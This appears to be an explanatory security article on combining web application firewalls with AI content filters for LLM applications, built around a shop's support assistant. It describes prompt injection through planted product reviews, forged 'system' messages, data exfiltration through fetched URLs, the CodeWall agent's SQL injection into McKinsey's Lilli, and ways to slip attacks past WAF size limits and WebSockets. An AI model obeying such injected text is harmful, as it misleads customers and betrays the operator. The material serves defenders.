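# Web application firewalls and AI content filters: why a generative AI application needs both

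## What the two kinds of filter are and what they protect

A web application firewall (WAF) sits in front of a web application and uses rules to allow, block or limit HTTP requests, the messages that browsers and other programs send to ask a website for something. A content filter is a classifier that judges the meaning of a text. An LLM application sends text to a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from very large amounts of writing how to continue a text, and then shows or acts on what the model writes. Most LLM applications are also web applications, so they face both the attacks that engineers built WAFs to stop and attacks that consist of ordinary sentences. Anyone protecting such an application soon has to decide whether one filter can replace the other.

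For example, an online kitchenware shop might have a support assistant on its site that answers customers in a chat window, looks up orders in the shop's database and reads product reviews when customers ask about the goods. In one message, a customer asks whether order 48213 has left the warehouse and whether other buyers find the kettle noisy.

### One question on its way through the shop

The browser puts the question in an HTTP request. The request contains an address on the shop's server, a method (here POST, for sending data), some headers, a cookie that identifies the session, and a body with the customer's question and order number in separate fields. The page may check the order number before sending the request, which saves the customer a failed attempt. This check provides no security, because an attacker can bypass the page and write the request directly, as MDN's web developer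 guide *Input validation* warns.

The request passes through the WAF before it reaches the application. OWASP's *Web Application Firewall*, an entry in the archived wiki of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (a non-profit foundation), describes a firewall that applies rules to an HTTP conversation and works as a kind of reverse proxy, a server that receives traffic on a website's behalf. The rules generally cover common attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker gets database commands into a place meant for data, and cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's browser runs the attacker's code as if it were part of the site. A WAF usually checks for more than attack patterns. According to NGINX's documentation, its commercial WAF, App Protect, can enforce size limits, accept only listed HTTP methods, and allow or deny listed network addresses. The kettle question is short,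 uses a permitted method, comes from an ordinary home connection and matches no attack pattern, so the WAF lets it through.

The request then reaches the application interface, the part of the shop's own code that receives it. This code performs input validation, which checks that input has the expected type, length, structure and range. The order number must be a whole number of five digits, the message must be text of at most, say, 2,000 characters, and the body may contain no other fields. MITRE, the American organisation that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives a similar shopping example. A program multiplies the price by a quantity the customer chooses but does not reject negative numbers, so a customer who orders a negative quantity receives money. A range check prevents this. Validation can check much less in the sentence about the noisy kettle, because a question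 has no correct format, and MITRE concedes that validation does not always suffice where a program has to accept free-form text.

A content filter can be placed at this point. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the American standards institute NIST (2025) describes such filters as models that developers have specially prompted or trained to classify a user's input or a model's output as harmful or undesirable. Typically, the filter reads the customer's message and returns a score for how likely the message is to belong to some unwanted category. The filter acts if the score is above a set threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more innocent questions. A control's detection rate is the share of real attacks it catches, and a false positive is a harmless request or response it blocks. WAFs produce false positives too. The kettle question scores low, so the filter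 lets it through.

Now the application assembles the prompt, the text the model will read. It starts with the developer's instructions, which tell the model to be polite, discuss only the shop's goods and never promise a refund. NIST and most developers call these instructions the system prompt. The application then adds descriptions of the tools the model may request, the customer's question, and a dozen reviews of the kettle fetched from the shop's own pages. The customer sees only the question. Much of the rest is called hidden context. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026), OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover hidden context and to keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

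This step makes prompt injection possible, which is text that makes a model depart from its developer's instructions. It works because the model receives the whole prompt as one run of text, with no enforced boundary between instructions and data. The injection is direct if the user types the text, and indirect if the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. In the shop, an attacker can plant instructions in a product review that interfere with a customer's chat months later. The WAF also let the review through when it was posted, because it was a well-formed product review.

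A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its maker or operator has forbidden, such as abuse or instructions for a crime. OWASP's older *LLM01* equated direct prompt injection with jailbreaking, while its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* makes jailbreaking one form of prompt injection. The two overlap, but buyers of content filters should distinguish them. For example, a line in a review could get the shop's assistant to praise a rival's kettle, against the shop's instructions. The reply would contain nothing objectionable, so a filter that looks only for objectionable content would not stop it.

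The model cannot open the shop's database, but it can write a tool call, which is a request that the application carries out. Here, the call contains the name of the order-lookup function and the number 48213. The application runs the lookup and adds the result to the prompt as text, and the model writes again. NIST calls systems that repeat this loop many times to reach a goal agents. A content filter can also check the model's finished answer before the browser displays it. The customer learns that the kettle shipped on Tuesday and that several buyers find it loud.

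### Form, format and meaning

A WAF mainly checks the form and origin of a request. Validation enforces a format the developer has specified. A content filter estimates what a text means.

The two filters make largely unrelated judgments, as two cases show. Suppose a customer writes, in good English, that he works for the shop and needs to see yesterday's orders. The request is well formed, comes from a clean address and contains text of a permitted length, so neither the WAF nor validation would refuse it. Only a control that evaluates the message's meaning could. Now suppose a program sends the assistant four thousand polite questions about kettles in a minute. A content filter that checks messages one at a time will have to process all four thousand, and will classify each as harmless. A WAF that limits requests per sender will stop most of them without analyzing their text.

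A WAF does look inside the body of a request. NGINX's product, for instance, extracts the text fields from one common message format and searches them for attack signatures and forbidden characters. This search only detects patterns of characters. Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* that a request for a role-play, or a polite attempt to talk the assistant out of its instructions, contains no such pattern and so escapes detection. They work for NeuralTrust, a security vendor, and propose a new kind of product to fill the gap, so they have an interest in the gap being wide. However, this particular claim follows from how signature matching works.

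The controls also differ in how certain their results are. Validation can check exactly whether an order number has five digits, and if it lets a six-digit number through, a developer can fix the bug permanently. A content filter only estimates, so it may score the same request differently when the wording changes. Even when it works as designed, it will block some harmless content and let some harmful content through.

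Product names don't reliably show which kind of filter a product contains. In TechTarget's *LLM firewalls emerge as a new AI security layer*, Richard Stiennon, an analyst at the research firm IT-Harvest, says vendors have not settled on the term "LLM firewall". Some use "AI firewall", and he classes the products as "model protection". IT-Harvest put the market at $30 million and another firm put it at $260 million for 2025, which suggests that they are not counting the same thing. Akamai (2026) sells a "Firewall for AI" that, by its own description, inspects prompts and responses, so it is a content filter. Other products are called "guardrail" or "prompt shield", and some combine both kinds of filter. The word "semantic" can also mislead, because MDN uses "semantic validation" to mean checking that a number is in the right range or that a value is on a list, while Vendrell Farreny and colleagues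 use "semantic layer" for the layer that deals with the meaning of language.

From here on, "WAF" means the filter that applies rules to HTTP requests, and "content filter" means any classifier that evaluates the meaning of a prompt, a retrieved text or a response. The terms refer to these separate functions even when one product performs both.

### Three routes of attack

An attacker can bypass the assistant and attack the web software around it. For example, the attacker might enter an order number with a quotation mark at the end on the shop's order page. If the application pastes that input straight into a database command, the quotation mark can end the data early, and the database may treat whatever follows as part of the command. This attack doesn't involve the language model and would have worked before the shop had an assistant.

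Attackers can manipulate the model with ordinary language. For example, a review might give the kettle four stars, praise the colour, and end by asking shopping assistants to mention another brand. A person would skim past that request, but the model may act on it and send the shop's customers elsewhere. Users can also manipulate the model directly, through what they type. *Why AI systems might never be secure* (Willison, 2025) quotes The Economist's account of the delivery firm DPD, which switched off its customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers noticed that it would swear at their request. In both cases, what the assistant says can embarrass a firm or mislead a buyer, but no other system takes any action.

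That changes once other software, such as a database, a browser or a program that runs commands, acts on the model's output. Such software is called a downstream component, and the third route reaches it through the model. Suppose a shop lets the model write its own database queries, and a customer tells the assistant that her order is under the name O'Reilly. If nothing escapes the apostrophe (marks it as part of the data), it can cut the query short, as the stray mark on the order page did, and the customer gets an error message. MITRE uses the same surname to show the limits of validation, since the name is valid and rejecting it would be wrong. An attacker who chooses his "surname" carefully may get the database to run his own command. NIST lists the execution of an attacker's SQL queries as one possible result of prompt-based attacks.

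A similar attack can happen in the browser. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary of OWASP's current list of risks, mentions chat windows that automatically fetch outside resources named in the model's answer. An attacker who can get the model to write a web address containing a customer's details can collect those details when the chat window fetches the address, without anyone clicking a link.

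The harm an attacker can do by this route depends on the tools. David C suggests imagining the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to them. If the shop's lookup function returns any order to anyone who supplies a number, the attacker could get every customer's order history. A single attack may also use two routes, as when a planted review causes the model to make a tool call that the customer never asked for. Tracing the route is still worthwhile because it determines which controls could stop the attack. On the order page, a WAF rule or validation can reject a single quotation mark because the field should hold five digits. In the chat, a rule against the same character would block ordinary messages that contain an apostrophe, such as "where's my kettle?"

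There is little evidence on how often each route leads to harm. The list that OWASP (2026) published in August ranks prompt injection first, excessive agency (a model with more tools or permissions than it needs) third, and improper output handling, the entry closest to the O'Reilly case, tenth. Practitioners' votes make up three quarters of that ranking. Invicti reports that the remaining quarter comes from a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection would not have made the list on the incidents alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if such attacks were rare, or if victims did not notice or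 report them. The list also has no separate entry for ordinary attacks on the web software around the model, but this does not mean that those attacks have stopped.

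## What firewall rules catch in an AI application and what they cannot see

Attackers still target the web software around the model. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added flaws in two products made for LLM applications, Langflow and LiteLLM, to its public list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. A WAF can stop some attacks of this kind. It compares the characters in a request with known patterns and adds up points for the matches, which explains both what it catches and what it misses.

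### From a request to a score

The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a convenient example because anyone can read its rules. The *CRS Documentation* describes it as a free set of rules for generic attack detection. The rules run on ModSecurity, an open-source firewall engine, and on compatible WAFs. Cloudflare and Microsoft Azure, which sell WAFs as a service, offer their own versions of the CRS.

A firewall first parses the request, separating the address, method, headers, cookies and body. The body of the shop's chat request is JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values, so the firewall has to find the order number and the message inside it. It then decodes these values, because programs can write the same character in several ways (a space often appears as "%20") and an attacker may pick an unusual one to hide a pattern the firewall would otherwise recognise.

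Mistakes in either step leave gaps. OWASP CRS's *CRS versions 4.28.0, 4.25.1 LTS and 3.3.10 released* (2026) explains that the project's July 2026 release changed how the rules inspect attributes in XML, another format for request bodies. If no rule inspects some part of a request, an attack in that part adds nothing to the score, even if its pattern is well known.

Each rule looks for a pattern in certain parts of the request. One rule in OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, for instance, matches if the Content-Length header, which should give the size of the body as a number, contains anything other than digits. A match adds points to a running total instead of immediately blocking the request. A critical rule adds 5 points, an error 4, a warning 3 and a notice 2. The firewall usually logs the rule's number, the data that matched and the address the sender asked for. After the last request rule,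 it compares the total with a threshold and denies the request if the total reaches it. The default threshold is 5, so one critical match is enough to block a request.

*Anomaly Scoring* describes version 3 of the rule set. According to *Migrating CRS 3 to 4 part 4 scoring* (2026), version 4 kept the four scores, and operators set the thresholds in the same way. Microsoft Azure uses the same scores and also acts at a threshold of 5.

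The firewall scores the response separately and blocks it at 4 points by default. Every response rule adds at least 4 points by default, so a single match keeps the response from the user. By then, the application has already handled the request. If the shop's assistant could issue refunds, blocking its reply would not reverse a refund it had already issued.

### Two requests to the shop

Suppose an attacker types a quotation mark and a fragment of SQL into the order-number field to make the database return every order. CRS has more than 50 rules for SQL injection, so an attack like this tends to match several. If three critical rules match, the request scores 15, and the firewall denies it before it reaches the shop's code. According to OWASP CRS, real SQL injection attacks easily score 15, 20 or more.

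Suppose a customer types into the chat, "Could you give me the addresses of the last ten people who bought this kettle?" The sentence contains no database syntax, script or file path, so no rule matches and the score is 0, which would not reach even a lower threshold.

The threshold matters a great deal for the first request, though. At a threshold of 10, an attack has to match two critical rules or a larger number of minor ones. SQL injection usually does, but CRS covers some rarer attacks with a single rule. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* gives the example of a planned rule against IMAP injection, an attack on mail servers. Such an attack would normally score only 5, so a firewall with a threshold of 10 could not block it. The project therefore advises operators to keep the threshold at 5 and to raise it only temporarily, while they deal with false positives.

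Not every vendor follows this advice. Cloudflare offers thresholds of 25, 40 and 60 for its version of the rule set, with 40 as the default. If a critical rule adds five points there too, the attack on the order page would pass at all three settings. The CRS project names Cloudflare as a vendor whose high default lets attacks through, but Cloudflare warns in its documentation that even a threshold of 25 may block file uploads. Cloudflare's separate, in-house rules may still block a request that passes its version of CRS. Products that "include the OWASP rules" can provide very different degrees of protection, so a buyer should ask which threshold a product uses.

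### How strict the rules are

A second setting, the paranoia level, determines how many rules run. There are four levels, and each adds rules to the level below. OWASP CRS's *What are the Paranoia Levels* gives level 1 as the default.

The project recommends level 1 for everyone who runs a web server and says the rules at that level hardly ever raise false alarms. Level 2 is for sites that handle real user data, such as an off-the-shelf online shop. Level 3 is for sites such as online banking, where the project expects and accepts many false positives. The project says level 4 detects almost every possible attack, but it also flags a lot of legitimate traffic, and an operator may need many weeks to write the exceptions that make it usable.

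OWASP CRS gives neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate for any level. Both would depend on the site, since a form that accepts computer code will trigger rules that a form for telephone numbers never does. An operator can test a higher level without turning customers away, because CRS can run that level's rules and log their matches without adding them to the score. The shop could block at level 1 and log level 2 matches for a few weeks to see what level 2 would have blocked.

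Raising the level would not stop the request for ten customers' addresses, since the extra rules also search for patterns of characters.

### Temporary rules for new flaws

Generic rules cannot cover every flaw in every product. When someone discloses a new flaw, a WAF vendor can write a rule that matches requests exploiting it, often for one address and one field. Security engineers call this virtual patching. CrowdSec, a vendor, supports both these specific rules and the broader patterns in CRS, and distinguishes between them.

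A flaw in Mesop, a Python framework for building user interfaces, shows why a firewall may need a rule written for a single flaw. According to Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026) of April 15, attackers could run their own code on a server without logging in by sending Base64 text in the body of a request. Base64 encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so a rule that searches for the raw text of a command will not find it. A rule written for this flaw can look for the encoded text where it arrives and decode it.

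Vendors have to weigh speed against the risk of blocking legitimate traffic. In the April release, Cloudflare switched a rule for a flaw in Cisco's management software from logging to blocking. Logging matches before blocking them shows which harmless requests a rule would catch. In October 2026, Cloudflare issued an emergency rule for a flaw in Citrix's NetScaler products that blocked matching requests from the start. Cloudflare still strongly recommended that customers install the latest software. A temporary rule leaves the flaw in place, and an attacker who finds another way to write the request may get past the rule.

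Firewall rules may not be able to block attacks on some flaws without breaking the application. After researchers reported several flaws in the web frameworks React and Next.js, Cloudflare said it was still investigating whether it could safely block attacks on three of them. If the malicious requests closely resemble the ones an application needs, the operator can only install the fix or switch off the affected feature.

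### Flaws in LLM frameworks and gateways

Developers often build LLM applications from ready-made components, and these have ordinary software flaws too. Langflow is a popular tool for assembling agents and similar workflows. One of its endpoints (an address where software accepts requests from other programs) works without a login so that visitors can use workflows the owner has made public. It should have run only the owner's workflows, but, as MITRE's *CVE-2026-33017* records, it also accepted workflows from visitors and ran any Python code in them without isolating it from the rest of the server. A stranger could therefore take control of the machine without sending a prompt to a model.

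CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on March 25, 2026, and set an April 8 deadline for fixing it, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). The developers fixed it in version 1.9.0. By early August, CISA had listed another Langflow flaw that let outsiders run code, this time by combining several functions. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that it affected versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, so operators who had upgraded to 1.9.0 in the spring but no further were still exposed.

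LiteLLM is a gateway, a server that passes an application's requests to models from different providers. It also stores the keys to the provider accounts. LiteLLM looked up each connecting program's own access key in a database. OSV's *CVE-2026-42208*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that LiteLLM pasted the program's key into the text of the database query. An attacker could put SQL in a request header in place of the key and read the database without logging in. According to CERT.UG's *LiteLLM Pre-Authentication SQL Injection*, a warning from Uganda's computer emergency team, this exposed the credentials for every provider account the gateway managed.

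The prompt in such a request could be a harmless question about a kettle, which a content filter would rightly pass. A WAF in front of the gateway would receive the header, but it would stop the attack only if one of its rules checked the header for SQL. If the gateway sits behind the application, as it would in the shop, traffic from inside the network can reach it without passing through the WAF on the public website.

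Operators had little time to react. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) cites the security firm Sysdig, which saw attempts to exploit the flaw about 36 hours after its disclosure. CISA listed the flaw on May 8 and gave federal agencies until May 11 to install the fix. A firm that updates its software monthly would have needed to add a temporary firewall rule or take the gateway off the public internet.

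### McKinsey's Lilli

Staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use an internal AI assistant called Lilli to search the firm's documents and discuss client work. On February 28, 2026, an autonomous AI agent run by CodeWall, a security startup, found a way into Lilli's database. CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so the story also advertises its service. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, said he was the company's only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*.

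CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's endpoints. Most required authentication (proof of who is sending the request), but 22 did not, and one of those wrote users' search queries to the database.

Lilli's programmers had protected only part of that step. A search request in JSON might pair the field name "query" with the value "retail banking". The application passed the value to the database separately from the command, so the database could not run it as an instruction. But the application inserted the field name directly into the command, and someone who writes a request by hand can put any text there. Field names normally come from the application's own pages and never vary, which may be why nobody treated them as dangerous.

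Michael D'Angelo, a co-founder of the security vendor Promptfoo, notes that the usual protection for values does not work for table and column names (D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*). A program has to check these names against a fixed list instead. The shop's validation does this when it refuses any field it doesn't expect.

Lilli's error messages repeated the field names, so the agent could tell that its text had reached the database command. Over fifteen attempts, the errors revealed more and more of that command, until the database returned live data. CodeWall says the agent then used a second flaw to read individual employees' search histories.

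The same database held Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall says the injection allowed writing as well as reading, so an attacker could have replaced those prompts with a single HTTP request. It does not claim that its agent changed any. If someone had changed them, Lilli might have given slanted advice or dropped its restrictions for every consultant at once, without a jailbreak. D'Angelo concludes that the way in was ordinary and that the AI system increased the possible damage.

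CodeWall and McKinsey give different accounts of how much the agent saw. CodeWall claims it had full access to the production database within two hours, and lists 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. It adds that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

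Both accounts could be true. CodeWall mostly counts what its agent could reach, while McKinsey's statement covers only what investigators found about actual access to client information. It does not mention the system prompts or the employees' own messages. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), a commentary, draws this distinction and notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or attack requests. CodeWall's totals might be records the agent retrieved or only row counts from the database. The commentary also rejects CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt leaves no trace in the logs, since that depends on what the database's owner chooses to record.

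The files are one example of how the claims grew. The Financial Times describes CodeWall's claim as access to a list of file names, but Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) reports that the agent accessed 728,000 confidential files. A person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the firm stored the files separately and that they were "never at risk". In CodeWall's favour, Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended his post before publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures, but its public statement confirms none of them.

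A content filter that checks prompts does not guard this route, because the attack was in a field name and worked on the database without involving the model. Nobody has shown whether a WAF would have stopped it. CodeWall does not say whether Lilli had one, and it did not publish the requests, so nobody else can run them through a rule set. SQL in a field name could have scored highly if the firewall parsed the JSON and its rules covered names as well as values. But D'Angelo cites research by the security firm Claroty on SQL written with JSON syntax to get past WAFs. Price also told The Stack that ZAP, a widely used scanner, had failed to find the flaw, as had McKinsey's own tests for more than two years. Scanners send test requests and look for signs of weakness, so these failures don't show how a firewall would have scored the agent's requests.

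### Attacks that look like normal traffic

An attacker can exploit two of the reported weaknesses in Lilli without sending any suspicious characters. The first is the missing authentication. A request to an unprotected endpoint looks like any visitor's request to a public page, and nothing in it shows that the developers meant to require a login. An operator can write a firewall rule that requires a login cookie at certain addresses, but somebody has to list those addresses, and an endpoint that the developers forgot to protect may well be missing from the list too. A simple rule of this kind also checks only that a cookie is present, so an attacker can get past it with a made-up one.

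The second is access to other users' records, which D'Angelo calls broken object-level authorization. The application takes a record number and returns the record without checking that this user may see it. Suppose a customer of the kitchenware shop changes 48213 to 48214 in the address of the order page. The new request has the same method, a valid cookie and a five-digit number, so it passes validation and scores 0. Order 48214 belongs to someone else, but that is recorded only in the shop's database, which the WAF does not check.

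A rate limit will slow down a sender who requests thousands of consecutive order numbers in an hour, and the log will record the requests. It will not stop a neighbour from looking up one customer's address, or an attacker who sends requests slowly enough to stay under the limit.

The chat request for ten other customers' addresses depends on the same missing check, since the model may well write the tool calls to look up those orders. The code that runs those calls has to check which customer is logged in and return only that customer's orders, whatever order numbers the model supplies.

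## Setting up the firewall and request checks for prompts

Default firewall settings suit web forms with short fields. Chat users send long free text, sometimes containing code, and often receive the answer in pieces, so an operator has to check several settings before relying on a WAF in front of an LLM application. The first step is for the application's own code to strictly check the parts of a request that have a fixed format. These checks keep requests small and regular, which makes the firewall easier to set up.

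### Structure, length and roles

Requests to a model usually have a standard shape. In Microsoft's example for testing a firewall in front of its Azure OpenAI service, the JSON body names a model and lists messages, each with a role and some content. The role "user" marks what a person typed. Other common roles are "system", for the developer's instructions, and "assistant", for the model's earlier replies.

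The shop's server should not accept that whole structure from a browser. If it forwards whatever it receives, a customer can write a request by hand, add a message with the role "system", and give the model new instructions with the developer's authority. The customer can also invent an "assistant" message in which the model has already agreed to a refund, or name a more expensive model. The simplest remedy is to keep the conversation on the server and accept only the new message from the browser. The server then assigns the role "user" and chooses the model. If the browser has to send the history, the server should refuse every role except "user" and "assistant", and trust the assistant messages no more than the customer's text, since a customer can forge them.

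Besides checking the order number and the message, the chat endpoint should accept only POST requests in JSON and refuse any text that isn't valid UTF-8, the usual way of encoding characters as bytes. It should also refuse requests that repeat a field, because the firewall may read one copy and the application the other.

The declared format determines how the firewall reads the body. CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* warns that allowing an extra content type without turning on the right parser may let attackers bypass the firewall completely. According to Google Cloud's *Request body content parsing*, Google's firewall, Cloud Armor, treats the body as one long string unless the operator turns on JSON parsing. Without that parsing, the structure of ordinary JSON can match attack patterns by itself.

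A length limit should specify whether it counts characters or bytes, because the shop's maximum of 2,000 characters is about 2 KB of English but about 8 KB of emoji. If customers can upload a photo of a broken kettle, the server should check that the file's opening bytes match an image format it accepts, because the sender chooses both the file's name and its declared type. Even a genuine image can contain written instructions, which a model that reads images may follow.

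A developer can test these checks by manually sending a request that contains a "system" message or an extra field. If the assistant answers as usual, the checks aren't working. A sudden rise in rejected requests after a new release usually means someone changed the request format in the page but not on the server.

These checks do not establish what the sender of a message is asking for. In *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI*, a vendor's launch post, Molteni contrasts LLM applications with a bank's website, where developers can define the permitted operations, such as checking a balance or making a transfer. Developers cannot list every sentence an LLM application should permit. They might refuse any message containing "ignore", a word common in injections, but a customer may well write "ignore my last message, I've found the order number", and an attacker can use another word or language.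 Validation can still limit how much text a customer sends and which part of the prompt it goes into.

### How much of the body the firewall reads

Many firewalls inspect only the beginning of a long request. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sets its WAF's inspection limit according to where the operator attaches the firewall. The limit is lowest on an Application Load Balancer, which spreads requests over several servers. It is higher on CloudFront, which delivers websites from servers close to their visitors, but AWS charges extra there for inspecting request bodies above 16 KB.

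| Firewall | Inspected by default | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, on an Application Load Balancer | 8 KB | 8 KB |
| AWS, on CloudFront or API Gateway | 16 KB | 64 KB |
| Google Cloud | 64 KB | 64 KB |
| Cloudflare, Professional and Business plans | 8 KB | 1 MB, through customer support |
| Cloudflare, Enterprise plan | 128 KB | 1 MB, through customer support |
| Cloudflare, Free plan | 1 MB | 1 MB |

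Cloudflare's default payload limit is higher for free customers than for paying ones because the company reversed an increase only on paid plans. In December 2025, it raised the limit to 1 MB on every plan to better detect attacks on a flaw in React. Cloudflare's *Increased WAF payload limit for all plans* (2025) explains that requests to React applications can commonly be that large. According to Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025), the change led to a surge in false positives, so the company restored the lower limits on paid plans. Free sites had seen no such surge and kept the 1 MB limit.

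Suppose the shop's page sends the whole conversation with every new message, and one conversation has grown to 200 KB. A firewall with a 64 KB limit inspects the first 32% of it, and one with an 8 KB limit inspects 4%. Chats normally list their messages from oldest to newest, so the firewall inspects the same opening messages each time and never reaches the customer's newest one. An attacker doesn't need a long conversation, since he can fill the first 64 KB with harmless text. If AWS's firewall allows the request, the application receives all 200 KB.

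AWS offers three settings for how a rule handles an oversized body. With "Continue", the default outside the AWS web console, the rule checks the part it can read. With "Match", the rule treats the request as if it had found its pattern, so a blocking rule blocks every oversized request. With "No match", the rule doesn't even check the first 64 KB. Operators can't always choose the setting in rule groups that someone else maintains, so AWS suggests placing a rule before those groups to block any request whose body exceeds the limit.

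The firewall on Microsoft's Application Gateway has separate settings for how much of a request body it inspects and for the largest request it accepts. When it is blocking attacks, it also blocks requests over the size limit, but when it is only logging them, it inspects the body up to the limit and ignores the rest. Long conversations may therefore work throughout a logging-only trial and fail once the operator turns on blocking. Cloudflare marks requests whose bodies it inspected only in part, and an operator can write a rule that blocks marked requests only at the chat's address.

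Blocking oversized requests is the better choice for a chat if legitimate requests are small. Requests stay small if the server stores the conversation, because each one then contains a single message, which in English takes up a quarter of even the 8 KB limit. The earlier messages already passed through the firewall when the customer sent them. If customers need to upload long documents, the shop can give uploads their own address and accept that the firewall will check only the start of each file. The application then has to enforce the maximum file size, because a firewall that receives only the first 64 KB cannot reliably enforce a limit of, say, 1 MB.

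If the limit is too low for real use and the firewall blocks requests that exceed it, chats work at first and fail once they get long. If the firewall inspects only part of those requests instead, nobody would notice a fault. To check for partial inspection, a tester can write a log-only rule for a harmless made-up word, then send the word once near the start of a long request and once near the end. If only the first one appears in the log, the firewall isn't reading the whole body. If neither appears, someone may have turned body inspection off. With that setting off, Microsoft's Front Door firewall, for example, checks only the headers and the address.

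### When customers paste code

A firewall cannot distinguish a question about SQL from an attack that uses SQL. This matters more for a programming assistant, whose users routinely paste code into the chat, than for a kitchenware shop, whose customers rarely do.

Willison (2025) seems to have run into this problem while preparing a newsletter on Substack, a publishing service. The text editor failed to save his draft, which included a worked example of an SQL injection attack, and displayed only "Network error". He was able to send the newsletter after deleting the example. A firewall probably caused the error, though he did not confirm this.

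*WAF blocking n8n MCP / REST API workflow updates with Code nodes*, a post on the forum of the hosting company Render, describes another case, in which the firewall was visible. A user's AI tool edited automated workflows, and updates with three or more blocks of JavaScript failed with a Cloudflare block page, while smaller ones went through. Either a firewall that adds up points for matches or a limit on size could produce that result. Oxygen XML's *AWS WAF (Web Application Firewall) Blocks Valid Requests* tells users of an online editor that AWS's rules may block a document just because it contains a file path to an image in a neighbouring folder.

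Operators usually start the firewall in log-only mode, which Microsoft calls detection mode and AWS calls Count. Microsoft says reading the logs and adjusting the rules might take several weeks. The firewall stops no attacks during that time, so an operator who already knows which rules cause trouble should set only those to log and let the others block. If a firewall has logged thousands of matches over several months and blocked nothing, someone has probably forgotten to turn on blocking.

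The logs need protection too, because a record of a match may include the matching text. CRS gives the example of a user whose password is "/bin/bash", the location of a common command program. Every login triggers a rule, and the firewall writes the password to the log. People type addresses and card numbers into chats, so the shop should restrict who can read these logs and delete them after a fixed period.

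Once the log has identified the rule, the operator can exempt one field at one address from it. CRS (2026) recommends making such exemptions as narrow as possible, after checking that the application is behaving correctly. In one of the project's examples, a rule against certain HTML attributes keeps running everywhere except in the text field of the page for new posts. The shop could exempt the chat's message field from a rule that matches SQL keywords, and the rule would still score SQL in the order number. The firewall would no longer detect that pattern in the message field, which is safe if the application passes the message to the database separately from any command and escapes HTML before staff see the message in their browsers.

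This takes patience, because a programming assistant may trigger dozens of rules. Its operator may eventually exempt the message field from a whole category, such as all the rules against SQL injection. The firewall still applies those rules to the headers, cookies and other fields. Switching the rules off for the entire site would take less work, but Cloudflare warns that this reduces security everywhere on the site. Microsoft's Front Door firewall doesn't support exemptions for a match in a field's name. The shop doesn't need these exemptions because its server accepts only two field names, and the attack on Lilli is a good reason to keep checking names.

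Exempting the whole chat address takes a single rule and stops the complaints immediately. On Front Door, however, requests that match such a custom rule bypass all inspection, so the shop would lose its checks on headers, cookies and order numbers as well as the message. Attackers could read LiteLLM's database by putting SQL in a request header, and this rule would let such a request through. Microsoft also offers exceptions that skip only its ready-made rules and keep other protections active. The operator can limit such an exception to requests with a particular header, but any sender who learns the header can add it. For most chats, exempting a single field is worth the extra work.

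False positives are easy to miss because a customer whose message fails may leave without reporting it. AWS recommends alarms for unusual numbers of matches, regular audits of blocked traffic, and a page where users can report an unexpected 403, the HTTP code for a refused request. In a chat, the firewall can return a short JSON message for the chat window to display instead of a block page, as in one of Cloudflare's example rules. With such a message, Willison would not have had to ask ChatGPT to investigate his "Network error".

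### Streams and open connections

Chat applications usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. One method is Server-Sent Events, in which the browser sends an ordinary request and the server keeps the response open, sending text as the model produces it. Another is a WebSocket, a connection that begins as an HTTP request and then stays open for messages in both directions.

A firewall may inspect only the request that opens a WebSocket. Cloudflare says its WAF inspects nothing after the connection is established, and Microsoft says the same of its firewalls on Front Door and Application Gateway. With these firewalls, if customers sent their questions through a WebSocket, no firewall rule would check the questions, and a rate limit would count each connection as one request, however many messages the customer sent. Fastly claims that its firewall can inspect text messages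 inside a WebSocket if the operator installs Fastly's software in front of the application and turns the feature on.

It is simpler to send each question as its own POST request and stream only the answer. Every question then passes through the firewall rules and counts towards the rate limit. The choice of hosting can rule this out, because Front Door does not support Server-Sent Events. A developer who needs a WebSocket has to apply the validation and the rate limit to each message in the application code.

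AWS's firewall also does not apply its body rules to gRPC, a protocol that programs use to call one another. When a load balancer forwards requests over HTTP/2, a newer version of HTTP, the firewall by default inspects each request immediately, using whatever data has arrived. For most applications, AWS recommends a setting that makes the firewall wait for enough data. A chat that sends the full question before it expects an answer can use this setting.

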